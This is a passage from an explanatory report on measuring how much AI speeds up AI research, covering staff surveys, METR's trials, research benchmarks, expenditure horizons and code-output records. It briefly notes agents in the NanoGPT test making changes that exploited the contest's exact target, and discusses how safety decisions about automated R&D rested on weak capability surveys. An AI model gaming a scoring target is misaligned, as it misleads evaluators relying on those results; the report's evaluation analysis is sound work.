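Newer work has not resolved the conflict. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that experiment compute could be a strong complement to research labor but leaves the resulting bottleneck out of its model. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They propose that labs give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute and compare the results. Using AI labor instead of human labor would make the experiment cheaper.

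Their least expensive proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If each doubling alone would achieve little but the two together would double progress, labor and compute are strong complements. The survey could easily identify fixed proportions, where doubling the researchers alone would add nothing. Less extreme cases are harder to tell apart. With equal weights on labor and compute, twice the researchers would speed up research by a factor of 1.33 at an elasticity of 0.5, 1.41 under Cobb-Douglas and 1.47 at an elasticity of 2.58. Few managers could answer that precisely. Asking about ten times the researchers would separate these cases much more clearly, with speedups of 1.8, 3.2 and 4.6, but no manager has experienced a change that large.

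## What researchers inside the labs report

Greenblatt and Cotra both need a figure for how much faster researchers work with AI, and the most direct way to get one is to ask the researchers. Staff at frontier companies use new models before the public does, and they know which parts of their work have changed. Their published estimates rose from about 1.2x in late 2024 to about 12x in autumn 2026, but these came from different groups answering different questions, so they do not form a single series.

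### A question about algorithmic progress

The *AI 2027* team surveyed a handful of researchers between November 2024 and March 2025, most of whom replied in November. Unusually, it asked about the progress multiplier itself: "What is the current productivity multiplier on algorithmic progress due to AI assistance?" Respondents estimated the effect on their whole company, rather than on their own work, compared with a world without AIs newer than 2022.

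Four current researchers at frontier companies and one former researcher answered the question. The former researcher gave the lowest estimate, 1.05 to 1.1. The others said 1.15, 1.2, 1.3 and 2. The median is 1.2, or 1.25 without the former researcher.

The team's own estimates, shown in a panel on the scenario's website, were lower, at 1.05 for December 2024 and 1.13 for April 2025. In an online discussion that spring, Lifland gave several reasons for the difference. The panel used a later cutoff, 2023, which would lower the figure slightly. The team had also thought about the question for longer than the respondents, and gave weight to its own views. Most importantly, Lifland believed researchers underestimate how much a labor speedup shrinks when it is converted into a speedup in progress. Judging by their other answers, at least two of the five respondents had confused the two. He said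 he would have adjusted the answers less if respondents had explained how they got from one to the other.

Lifland conceded that the panel's early numbers were rough guesses that the team had probably made mostly independently of the survey. If 1.2 is a labor speedup, correcting it to 1.05 requires a labor exponent of about 0.27, slightly below the range Greenblatt finds plausible. Greenblatt's preferred exponent of 0.55 would give 1.1. The correction therefore looks large even if every respondent made the mistake, although the change of cutoff accounts for some of it.

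A critic in the same discussion cited conversations with engineers and researchers to argue that the true multiplier was probably closer to 2. Lifland did not accept that, but he agreed that repeating the survey, which he had no plans to do, would probably produce a median of at least 1.33. Later surveys had many more respondents, but their questions were about personal productivity, which is easier to judge and a less direct measure of the multiplier.

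### Anthropic's August 2025 study

In August 2025, when its most capable models were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them at length. In results published that December, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it raised their productivity by 50% on average (Anthropic, 2025). They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, for a gain of 20%.

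The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, defined productivity as getting more done in the same time. Respondents chose from brackets 20 percentage points wide, the highest being "more than 100%". The survey measured a person's output regardless of its importance to research. The sample also included people who build products, whose output has no direct effect on algorithmic progress.

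The top bracket matters for comparisons with later surveys, because an employee who had become ten times as productive had to choose the same answer as one who had slightly more than doubled her output. Fourteen percent of respondents chose it. If Anthropic counted each of them as a 110% gain when their true average was 300%, the average for the whole sample would have been about 77% instead of 50%. A survey with this scale could not have produced an average of 4x, however much AI had helped.

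Staff also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise, including data dashboards, documentation, extra tests, and exploratory projects that would not have been worth doing by hand. If Claude was involved in 59% of all work, this extra work made up about 16% of the total. If the extra work had no value, a 1.5x gain in output would be only a 1.26x gain in useful work, which is a rough lower bound. The true figure is probably between the two, since some exploratory projects lead to discoveries and an extra test can catch a bug that would have ruined an experiment.

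Anthropic also asked how Claude affected the time people spent on each kind of task and how much they produced. In most categories, people spent slightly less time and produced considerably more. Some spent much longer on tasks with Claude's help, usually because they had to debug or understand its code. A few thought the extra time was worthwhile because they kept working on problems they would once have given up on.

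The interviews help explain how people could use a model in more than half of their work but raise their output by only half. Engineers gave Claude work that was easy to check, self-contained or boring. They mostly handled high-level design and decisions requiring "taste" themselves. More than half of those surveyed said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. Several interviewees said that what they delegated was changing as the models improved.

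### Estimates in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has published newer staff estimates in its models' system cards. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, it surveyed fewer than 20 people, chosen mainly because they used its coding tools heavily. Their median estimate of the productivity gain was about 2x, and the mean was above 3x.

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, 16 staff members estimated gains from 30% to 700% (1.3x to 8x). The median was 100% (2x) and the mean was 152% (about 2.5x). If only one person answered 700%, the mean without that answer would be about 115%. The median was the same as for the previous model and the mean was lower. This is weak evidence that Opus 4.6 was less useful, because in groups this small, who happens to answer can affect the results more than a real improvement in the model.

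The 4x estimate that Greenblatt questioned comes from the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic surveyed technical staff about their productivity uplift "relative to zero AI assistance" and reported widely varying answers with a geometric mean of about 4x. According to METR, the survey was a Slack poll of 130 people. A geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n answers, gives extreme answers less influence than an ordinary mean does. If two people answer 2x and 8x, the ordinary mean is 5x and the geometric mean is 4x. Comparing the ordinary mean of 2.5x for Opus 4.6 with the geometric mean of 4x for Mythos Preview therefore understates how much the typical answer rose.

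It is less clear what the respondents meant by "uplift." METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys estimate how much AI speeds up their current work. Greenblatt believed that Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in some detail would put serial labor acceleration closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

Even accurate individual estimates may not describe the company as a whole. If nine engineers write code four times as fast as before, and a tenth who must review all of it works 1.2 times as fast, the geometric mean of their speedups is about 3.5x. But if the reviewer was already working at full capacity, finished code reaches the rest of the company only 1.2 times as fast. A sensible manager would move some engineers to reviewing, so the gap should narrow, but it may be wide in the first weeks after a new model arrives.

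#### Estimates of the overall effect

Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview card that experiment compute also limits research, and that the 4x survey result implied an "overall progress multiplier below 2×". It had also followed up several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. Each contribution was real, but smaller than people had first thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

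Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given a much lower figure in a podcast interview that February, when Opus 4.6 was new. He said coding models gave a "total factor" speedup of perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. In economics, total factor productivity is output relative to all inputs combined, so he was probably describing the company's overall rate of work rather than the speed of its staff. If so, his estimate is compatible with the survey's median of 2x. With a labor exponent of 0.3 and algorithms supplying two thirds of progress, doubling the speed of labor makes overall progress about 15% faster, or about 30% faster with Greenblatt's preferred exponent.

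#### Whether the model could replace a colleague

The cards also report whether respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One of 18 thought Mythos Preview already could. Four more gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on the software and tools around it. Respondents said its weaknesses included research taste, managing ambiguous week-long tasks, and checking its own work. Anthropic expected the numbers to fall if it discussed the answers with respondents, as had happened with the previous model.

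An AI may speed up a whole staff without being able to replace anyone, for example by doing half of everyone's tasks very quickly. Anthropic nevertheless relied on such a survey for an important safety decision. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the 16-person survey was the main basis for Anthropic's judgment of Opus 4.6's research abilities. METR (2026) had earlier found the survey too weak for that purpose.

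#### Reports from autumn 2026

Anthropic gave no new staff estimate of uplift in the assessment of AI research in its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1. It relied instead on its experience of using the model, its capabilities index, an internal test of diagnosing real engineering problems, and measures of research speed that it kept confidential. In a passage contributed to the card, METR said it suspected that the 4x reports for Mythos Preview had been too high. It also expected Mythos 5.1 to give a larger uplift than Mythos Preview had, but it did not estimate either one.

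In November, Cotra cited informal staff reports of about 12x with internal models. That is three times the figure from the April poll, but it comes from informal reports rather than a repeat of the poll. People with striking gains may be more likely to mention them, and the keenest users may get the newest internal models first.

METR had more evidence when it investigated Anthropic between August and October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed employee surveys and interviewed roughly 15 staff members. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which limits what outsiders can learn from the interviews.

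### METR's survey of value and speed

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers to try to separate the speed of their work from its value. They included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR found them mainly through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's contacts, so this was not a survey of frontier labs. On average, they had programmed for 12 years, used AI for programming for 19 months and used coding agents for 7 months. Half regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

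Speed meant how much AI changed the time people's tasks took. Value meant whatever the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable. METR considers value a much closer measure of a person's contribution to AI research, because AI changes which tasks people choose.

The extra dashboards in the hypothetical lab had this effect, and METR gives a similar example. A researcher who spends a tenth of her week on small websites that would take 30 times as long without AI could truthfully report being 3.9 times as fast, even if the websites contribute little to her research.

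METR asked about value in three ways:

- How many months would last month's work, or work of equal value, have taken without AI?
- How many copies of you, without access to AI, would your team have to hire to replace you?
- What fraction of the value of your work would you have produced without AI?

The months question roughly measures serial labor acceleration for one person, and the copies question roughly measures parallel labor acceleration. The answer to the third question should be about the reciprocal of the answer to the months question, so someone who says a month's work would have taken two months without AI should also say that a month without AI would have produced half the value.

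Median estimates of the change in value ranged from 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question, while the median estimate for speed was 3x. METR had expected the speed estimate to be higher than the value estimates, but was surprised that the gap was not wider.

The answers about value were less consistent. The months and fraction questions gave noticeably different results, although METR had designed them to match. METR also expected people to name more copies than months, because copies would have to coordinate, but found no clear sign that they did. Answers to the different value questions were moderately correlated, so respondents evidently had a rough sense of how much AI helped them, but one too imprecise to distinguish serial from parallel acceleration.

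METR also asked one of the value questions about the past and the future. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3x for March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x by March 2027.

#### Who reported the largest gains

People who used AI more, had more experience with it or worked at startups reported larger gains in value. METR employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew that developers in an earlier METR trial had overestimated how much AI helped them, and METR tentatively thinks this made their answers more accurate. But they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do.

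METR examined the seven people who gave at least two value estimates of 10x or more. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two others because their descriptions did not match its sense of what AI agents could do. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this had raised the quantity of the output more than its value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge.

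As another check, METR asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools. The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep them for that month. This suggests that people value the tools, but it is weak evidence on whether a twofold gain is right. An employee's extra output mostly benefits the employer, so even someone whose work had doubled in value might pay little to keep the tools. METR also had to use an AI model's guesses at respondents' salaries, and some people offered more than their entire estimated pay.

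The sample limits how far the results generalize. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to respond. METR paid about 70% of the participants, an average of $200 each. It removed 10 of the 359 original responses for inconsistent or implausible answers. Most of its main results do not depend on how strict that filter was, but the median for speed can change with the cutoff.

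### How much of the rise is real

Each row below gives the date that an estimate describes, which is sometimes a year before the survey.

| Date described | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024, recalled a year later | 132 Anthropic staff | Amount done in the same time | 1.2x (mean) |
| November 2024 to March 2025 | 5 current or former frontier researchers | Their company's algorithmic progress | 1.2x (median) |
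| March 2025, recalled a year later | 349 technical workers | Value of work | 1.3x (median) |
| August 2025 | 132 Anthropic staff | Amount done in the same time | 1.5x (mean) |
| November 2025 | Fewer than 20 Anthropic staff, mainly heavy users | Productivity with Opus 4.5 | 2x (median), over 3x (mean) |
| February 2026 | 16 Anthropic staff | Productivity with Opus 4.6 | 2x (median), 2.5x (mean) |
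| March 2026 | 349 technical workers | Value of work | 1.4x to 2x (medians) |
| March 2026 | 349 technical workers | Speed of work | 3x (median) |
| April 2026 | 130 Anthropic staff | Productivity with Mythos Preview, relative to no AI | About 4x (geometric mean) |
| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic staff, informally | Uplift from internal models | About 12x |

Part of the tenfold rise from 1.2x to 12x arises because the first figure measures progress and the second measures labor. If the five researchers in the *AI 2027* survey answered the question as written, Greenblatt's formula converts their median of 1.2x into a labor speedup of about 1.4x. The labor speedup would then have risen between eight- and ninefold.

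The choice of respondents could explain the whole increase from 1.5x in August 2025 to a median of 2x that November. In August, 14% of the staff already reported gains of more than 100%, which put the median for the quarter of staff with the largest gains above 2x. Anthropic also found that heavier Claude users reported larger gains, so a survey aimed at them would have selected many of the same people.

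The wording of the question has a similarly large effect. In METR's survey, the median estimate for speed was 1.5 to 2.1 times the medians for value, even though the same people gave both in the same month. If Anthropic's staff were thinking of speed in April 2026 and the same ratio applied to them, their 4x would correspond to a 1.9x to 2.7x gain in value, and the later 12x to a gain of 5.6x to 8x. This correction is crude because the ratio may differ for people with better models, and it may grow as AI makes more low-value tasks easy enough to be worth doing.

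The safest comparison is between answers that the same people gave to the same question. Anthropic's staff reported a rise from 1.2x to 1.5x over the year to August 2025, and METR's respondents reported a rise from 1.3x to 2x over the year to March 2026. That is growth of 25% and about 54%, far slower than the full table suggests. Both figures depend on respondents' memory of the previous year, but METR has some evidence that memory was not badly wrong. Developers in its trial around March 2025 believed at the time that AI was making them about 32% faster, close to the 1.3x that the survey's respondents later recalled.

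If the gain at Anthropic had grown as quickly as METR's respondents reported, it would have risen from 1.5x in August 2025 to about 2x by April 2026. The poll result was twice that. Some of the difference is probably real, because Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, which was more capable than the tools most of METR's respondents were using. But wording alone changed the results of METR's survey by up to a factor of two, and the August scale lowered the starting figure. Greenblatt's guesses of serial labor acceleration rose much less over a similar period, from about 1.3x with Opus 4.5 to 1.55x with Mythos Preview.

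The jump from 4x to 12x is harder to explain by wording, because both numbers describe uplift and any tendency to answer in terms of speed would presumably have inflated both. Either AI became much more useful to Anthropic's staff within about half a year, or the informal reports came from people with unusually large gains, or both. Without a repeat of the April poll, there is no good way to tell how much each contributed.

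METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, use larger samples, and ask managers or productivity researchers to estimate other employees' gains. It also wants to survey its own respondents again to compare their forecast of 2.5x for March 2027 with what they report then.

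## Testing self-reports with trials and tasks

However good the survey questions are, checking whether people's answers are right requires timing the work with and without AI, or giving AI systems research problems and scoring the results. Researchers have done both, though mostly with people outside the frontier labs or on small pieces of research.

### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran with 16 developers, who had contributed to their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor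 with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, both frontier models at the time.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% cut, and machine-learning experts a 38% cut.

The developers reported finishing in 20% less time with AI, which means working 1.25 times as fast, but they took 19% longer, which means working 0.84 times as fast. They therefore overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

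Becker and colleagues had the developers define each task before the coin flip because earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or completed changes, which can rise without any gain in productivity. In this trial, developers wrote 47% more code per hour of expected work when they could use AI. Because they also took longer, this was about 24% more code per hour actually worked, which a study that counted lines would have reported as a productivity gain.

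Screen recordings and interviews helped explain the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down.

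#### What carries over to frontier labs

The slowdown is poor evidence about lab researchers in late 2026. The developers' tasks took about two hours each, and the models they used could not reliably handle much longer ones. Coding agents can now finish some projects that would take a person days or weeks. Some causes of the slowdown may persist, since lab researchers also know their own code well and rely on unwritten knowledge. But they also write new code for experiments, and Becker and colleagues thought AI might already speed up small new projects considerably.

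As METR (2025) judged, the gap between belief and measurement probably appears in more settings than the exact slowdown does. Surveys have generally found larger gains than experiments, according to METR (2026), but most of the experiments are older and tested weaker AI. METR knew of no other study that had compared beliefs with measurements for the same people and the same quantity.

If Anthropic's staff overstated their speed by the same factor of 1.5, their April 2026 estimate of 4x would fall to about 2.7x. An error of this size made a slowdown look like a speedup in 2025 because the true effect was small, but most of a fourfold gain would remain after correcting for it. The error may not stay proportional as AI improves.

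### The follow-up and why it broke down

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with better tools and more people. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, working on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated in February that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. These are speedups of 1.22x and 1.04x, but both intervals include zero effect.

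METR considers the estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would bar them from using it on half their tasks. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

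For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI would shorten seven by 10% and the other three by 80%. If she submits only the seven to the trial, the measured time saving would be 10%, even though AI would save 31% across all ten.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for this pattern within the data and found a 6% speedup overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained the most. The developers evidently had some idea of where AI would help, which makes the tasks they didn't submit more of a problem, and no reanalysis can recover the results for those tasks.

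It had also become difficult for developers to report how long each task took, because they often started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited. Some left tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. Others produced work of different quality with AI, or wrote more tests and documentation. The 18% speedup is better evidence that AI had stopped slowing these developers down than of how much it was helping them.

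### Errors that make reports too high

When people estimate how much AI speeds up their work, they often include tasks they took on only because AI made them faster. METR (2026), in a note on task substitution, gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and code changes. A document takes her an hour with or without AI, but AI cuts the time for a code change from five hours to one. Her daily output therefore rises from four documents and 0.8 code changes to four of each.

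The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, so she could truthfully report working three times as fast. But if the value of her work is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it has risen only 2.24-fold. The gap would be wider if the extra code changes were worth very little. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick.

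Surveying only heavy users also inflates the result. Suppose 20 of a lab's 100 researchers use agents all day and work three times as fast, while the other 80 work 30% faster. The average for the lab is about 1.6x, but a survey of the 20 would give 3x.

People asked about progress also overstate the speedup if they report how much faster they work. By a formula from Greenblatt at Redwood Research, if everyone works twice as fast, the right answer is about 1.5x, not 2x.

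Memory is unreliable too, especially for people who last worked without AI months ago. If a researcher uses AI to finish a task in three hours that would have taken six by hand, but she remembers such tasks taking nine, she will report a speedup of 3x instead of 2x. She could also misremember in the other direction, but the 2025 trial suggests overstatement is more common, at least for coding. The developers in that trial misjudged their speedup even though they were doing similar tasks without AI during the same study.

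A person who saves time may create work for someone else. If AI cuts the time to write a change from six hours to two, the engineer is three times as fast. If it also raises a colleague's review time from one hour to two, the change takes four hours of work instead of seven, a speedup of only 1.75x. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found this bottleneck in review in data on 300 million work events at 718 firms. Agents raised coding productivity, but firms' output did not rise as much. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. METR's trials would have missed part of this extra work, because they counted the time developers spent responding to reviews but not the reviewers' time.

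Incentives can inflate reports even when people know the right answer. Employees of an AI company may own its shares, or have managers who want to see them succeed with its tools. If 20 people all work 1.5 times as fast with AI but 5 of them claim 3x, the average reported speedup rises to about 1.9x. How often people exaggerate for these reasons is unknown.

Moderate errors can multiply into a large one. If AI had doubled the value of someone's work, but she remembered unaided work as 1.5 times slower than it was, her estimate would rise to 3x. If she also answered about the new mix of tasks, as in METR's example, it would rise by another third, to 4x.

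### Errors that make reports too low

People who consider only their old tasks underestimate how much AI raises the value of their work. With AI, METR's engineer could finish her old day's work of four documents and 0.8 code changes in 4.8 hours, a speedup of 1.67x. The value of her work rises by more, 2.24x, because she can also do more of the work that AI has made faster. If someone divides her time sensibly, the gain in value should lie between the speedups on old and new tasks, although METR notes that it can fall outside that range if she misjudges how much AI helps with each task.

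Working on several tasks at once can also hide a gain. Suppose a researcher runs two agents in parallel on tasks that would each take three hours by hand. If each task still takes three hours from start to finish, she may report no speedup, or a trial may show none, even though she completes twice as much work.

People may also answer before they have learned to use a new model well. If it makes them 1.5 times as fast in the first week and 2.5 times as fast after two months, a survey in that first week will miss most of the benefit. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, but managing a group of agents may take longer to learn than using Cursor.

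Respondents can also overcorrect, as METR's own staff may have done. For example, a respondent who divides an accurate estimate of 2x by 1.5 would report 1.3x. And in a survey about whether a model is dangerous, employees who want it released have a reason to understate what it can do.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of the model's autonomy had become too easy, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

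METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticizes the survey's answer choices and wording. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. Anthropic also told respondents that the survey was a main input for ruling a higher level of risk in or out, and it put the question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might have encouraged people to understate the model's abilities.

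The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 people at random and all of them had immediately rejected the idea, as many as 17% of its staff could have disagreed with them, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Five of them initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not question those who had given the lowest answer, so the follow-up could correct only answers that were too high. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but it thought people might be more reluctant to suggest a high risk in a conversation than in a survey.

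One of the five never directly answered the original question, but Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR called the summary inaccurate, then removed this criticism from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR also objected that a survey about full replacement would miss a dramatic acceleration in which AI systems did all the engineering and experiments while people still chose the overall direction.

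METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. For future surveys, it recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option as low as 1%. It also suggested that Anthropic track algorithmic efficiency and research spending.

METR was less reassuring about later models. Its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the report's August edition, again found the risk of catastrophe low. But METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

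### Building an estimate from tasks

Researchers can estimate the speedup on each kind of task instead of asking for one overall number. They then multiply each speedup by the share of time people spend on that task when working with AI, and add up the products.

METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with an agent that makes her four times as fast, and four hours in meetings where AI doesn't help. She does 20 hours' worth of work in 8, so her overall speedup is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5.

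The calculation changes if the time shares describe her work before she had AI. Suppose she spent half of an eight-hour day coding and half in meetings. AI would cut the four hours of coding to one, so the same work would take five hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.6x. The 2.5x figure uses the same half share and fourfold speedup, but applies to her mix of tasks with AI. Using time shares from one period in the formula for the other gives the wrong answer.

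METR applied the method to 5,305 records of seven of its staff working with Claude Code in January 2026. An AI model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work. METR compared these estimates with the time the staff had spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message. Their estimated speedups on this work ranged from about 1.5x to about 13x.

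METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on how much more productive its staff had become. The AI's estimates typically differed from people's own by a factor of two to three, and most were too high. One researcher checked eight completed code changes and found that three and a half of them, which made up 47% of the estimated time, would not have been worth doing without AI. The person with the 13x speedup ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly used one at a time. This may explain the higher speedup, but some of the extra work may have had little value.

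#### When the tasks are not representative

The method gives misleading results if the tasks with known speedups differ from the rest of the work. People use AI where they expect it to help, so the tasks in their records are unlikely to be typical.

Suppose a researcher without AI spends 20 hours a week coding and 20 on other work. Records of her sessions with an agent show a fivefold speedup. If that applied to all her coding, her 40 hours of work would take 24, an overall speedup of 1.67x. But perhaps only 5 of her 20 hours of coding resemble the tasks in the records, and AI makes no difference to the other 15. The same work would then take 36 hours, so the true overall speedup would be 1.11x.

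METR's note on task substitution makes a similar criticism of a 2025 estimate by Tamkin and McCrory, who calculated that Claude could raise productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people used Claude for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for the tasks they observed by 80%. Claude may well cut the time needed to translate one paragraph by 80%, but that doesn't mean it would do the same for a professional translator's whole job, even though the occupational data put both in the same category of work.

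### Research-engineering benchmarks

AI companies and evaluators also give agents research problems to solve on their own. RE-Bench compares them with human experts on AI research tasks, MLE-bench covers machine-learning engineering, and PaperBench tests whether agents can reproduce published AI research. These tests don't depend on anyone's memory or opinion, and researchers can repeat them with every new model.

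A high score is still hard to convert into a progress multiplier. On both RE-Bench and PaperBench, agents did better than people when the budget of time or money was small and worse when it was large. The benchmark problems also come with a clear goal and a way to score the answer, whereas a researcher at a frontier lab often has to decide what to work on and whether a result means anything.

Benchmarks stop being useful once models solve nearly everything in them. If one model passes 95 of 100 tasks, a model that is twice as useful can pass at most five more. In comments reposted by the LessWrong user wunan, Hjalmar Wijk wrote in November 2025 that Opus 4.5 was close to this point on all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability. A few months later, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even its expanded set of software tasks as nearly saturated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported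 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 2026) that AI research abilities were becoming harder to measure.

### The expenditure horizon

A problem with no maximum score avoids saturation. In July 2026, METR proposed giving agents an optimization problem that people have long worked on and comparing how much agents and people improve the result per dollar. Agents tend to find easy improvements quickly and then stall, while people keep finding more. The budget at which people catch up is the agent's expenditure horizon.

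For example, suppose people need $2,500 for each 1% improvement. An agent spends $500 to find a 0.6% improvement that would have cost $1,500 in human labor, but it needs another $2,000 to reach 1%. Its expenditure horizon is $2,500, because at that point a person would have achieved the same improvement for the same money. A lab would save the most, $1,000 rather than the full $2,500, by stopping the agent after the first $500 and handing the problem to people.

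METR tried this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two leading contributors estimated how long they had spent on six of their improvements, and an AI model estimated the effort behind the others from their code and discussions. METR concluded that each 1% reduction in training time took people roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The estimate leaves out most of the time contributors spent discussing ideas and all the earlier research they drew on.

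Six AI models then tried to improve a version of the code from March 2026, each with a budget of around $10,000 for running the model and its experiments. METR remeasured their best results many times to rule out luck. All the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, which put their expenditure horizons at zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster, equivalent to one or two typical human contributions.

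The result depends heavily on what human progress costs:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

By METR's central estimate, even the best horizon is only slightly more than 1% of the roughly $250,000 of human labor that had gone into the contest. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and would have rejected changes that exploited the contest's exact target. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", though one of GPT-5.5's changes to how the program loads data was the kind of improvement people often make.

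The test may also have understated the agents' abilities. They had constant access to 32 powerful chips, and experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, probably because the agents used the chips wastefully. Earlier agents had contributed to the starting code, so some of the easiest improvements had already been made. The newest models in the test are also no longer the best available.

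Most importantly, the agents worked alone. An agent that stalls after a 1% improvement could still save a researcher a lot of time if she supplies the ideas and it writes the code. METR therefore wanted to measure people and agents working together, but thought such an experiment would be hard to organize.

### Comparing one model with another

METR ran a small version of that experiment a few months later. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud gave participants up to eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further for a particular purpose. They randomly assigned each participant to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

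This design avoids the main problem with METR's follow-up trial, because nobody has to work without AI. Everyone also has the same task, so participants can't hold back the work that AI would speed up most. But it measures the gain from one model to the next instead of the total gain over working without AI. Fable 5's total speedup on this task would be 3.6x if Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast, but 1.8x if Opus 4.6 made no difference.

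METR could build a longer record by comparing each new model with the one before it and multiplying the results. That would show how quickly uplift was growing on one kind of work. Making a script run faster is a favorable case for AI because an agent can measure every attempt within the session. The measurement also included only people's active working time, which leaves out the long waits for experiments in frontier research.

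## What code output and agent use reveal

Most trials and research tests study people outside the frontier labs, but the labs automatically record how much code their staff merge, how long their agents run and how many experiments they launch. Anthropic and OpenAI published some of these records in 2026. They cover the labs' own staff using the newest models, and they don't depend on anyone's memory. But they measure activity, and only some of it advances research.

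### Anthropic's eightfold increase in code

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 report on how much of its own work the company delegates to AI. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Merging adds a finished change to the shared codebase, so the count excludes discarded drafts. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, once Claude could run code instead of just suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as agents worked alone for longer.

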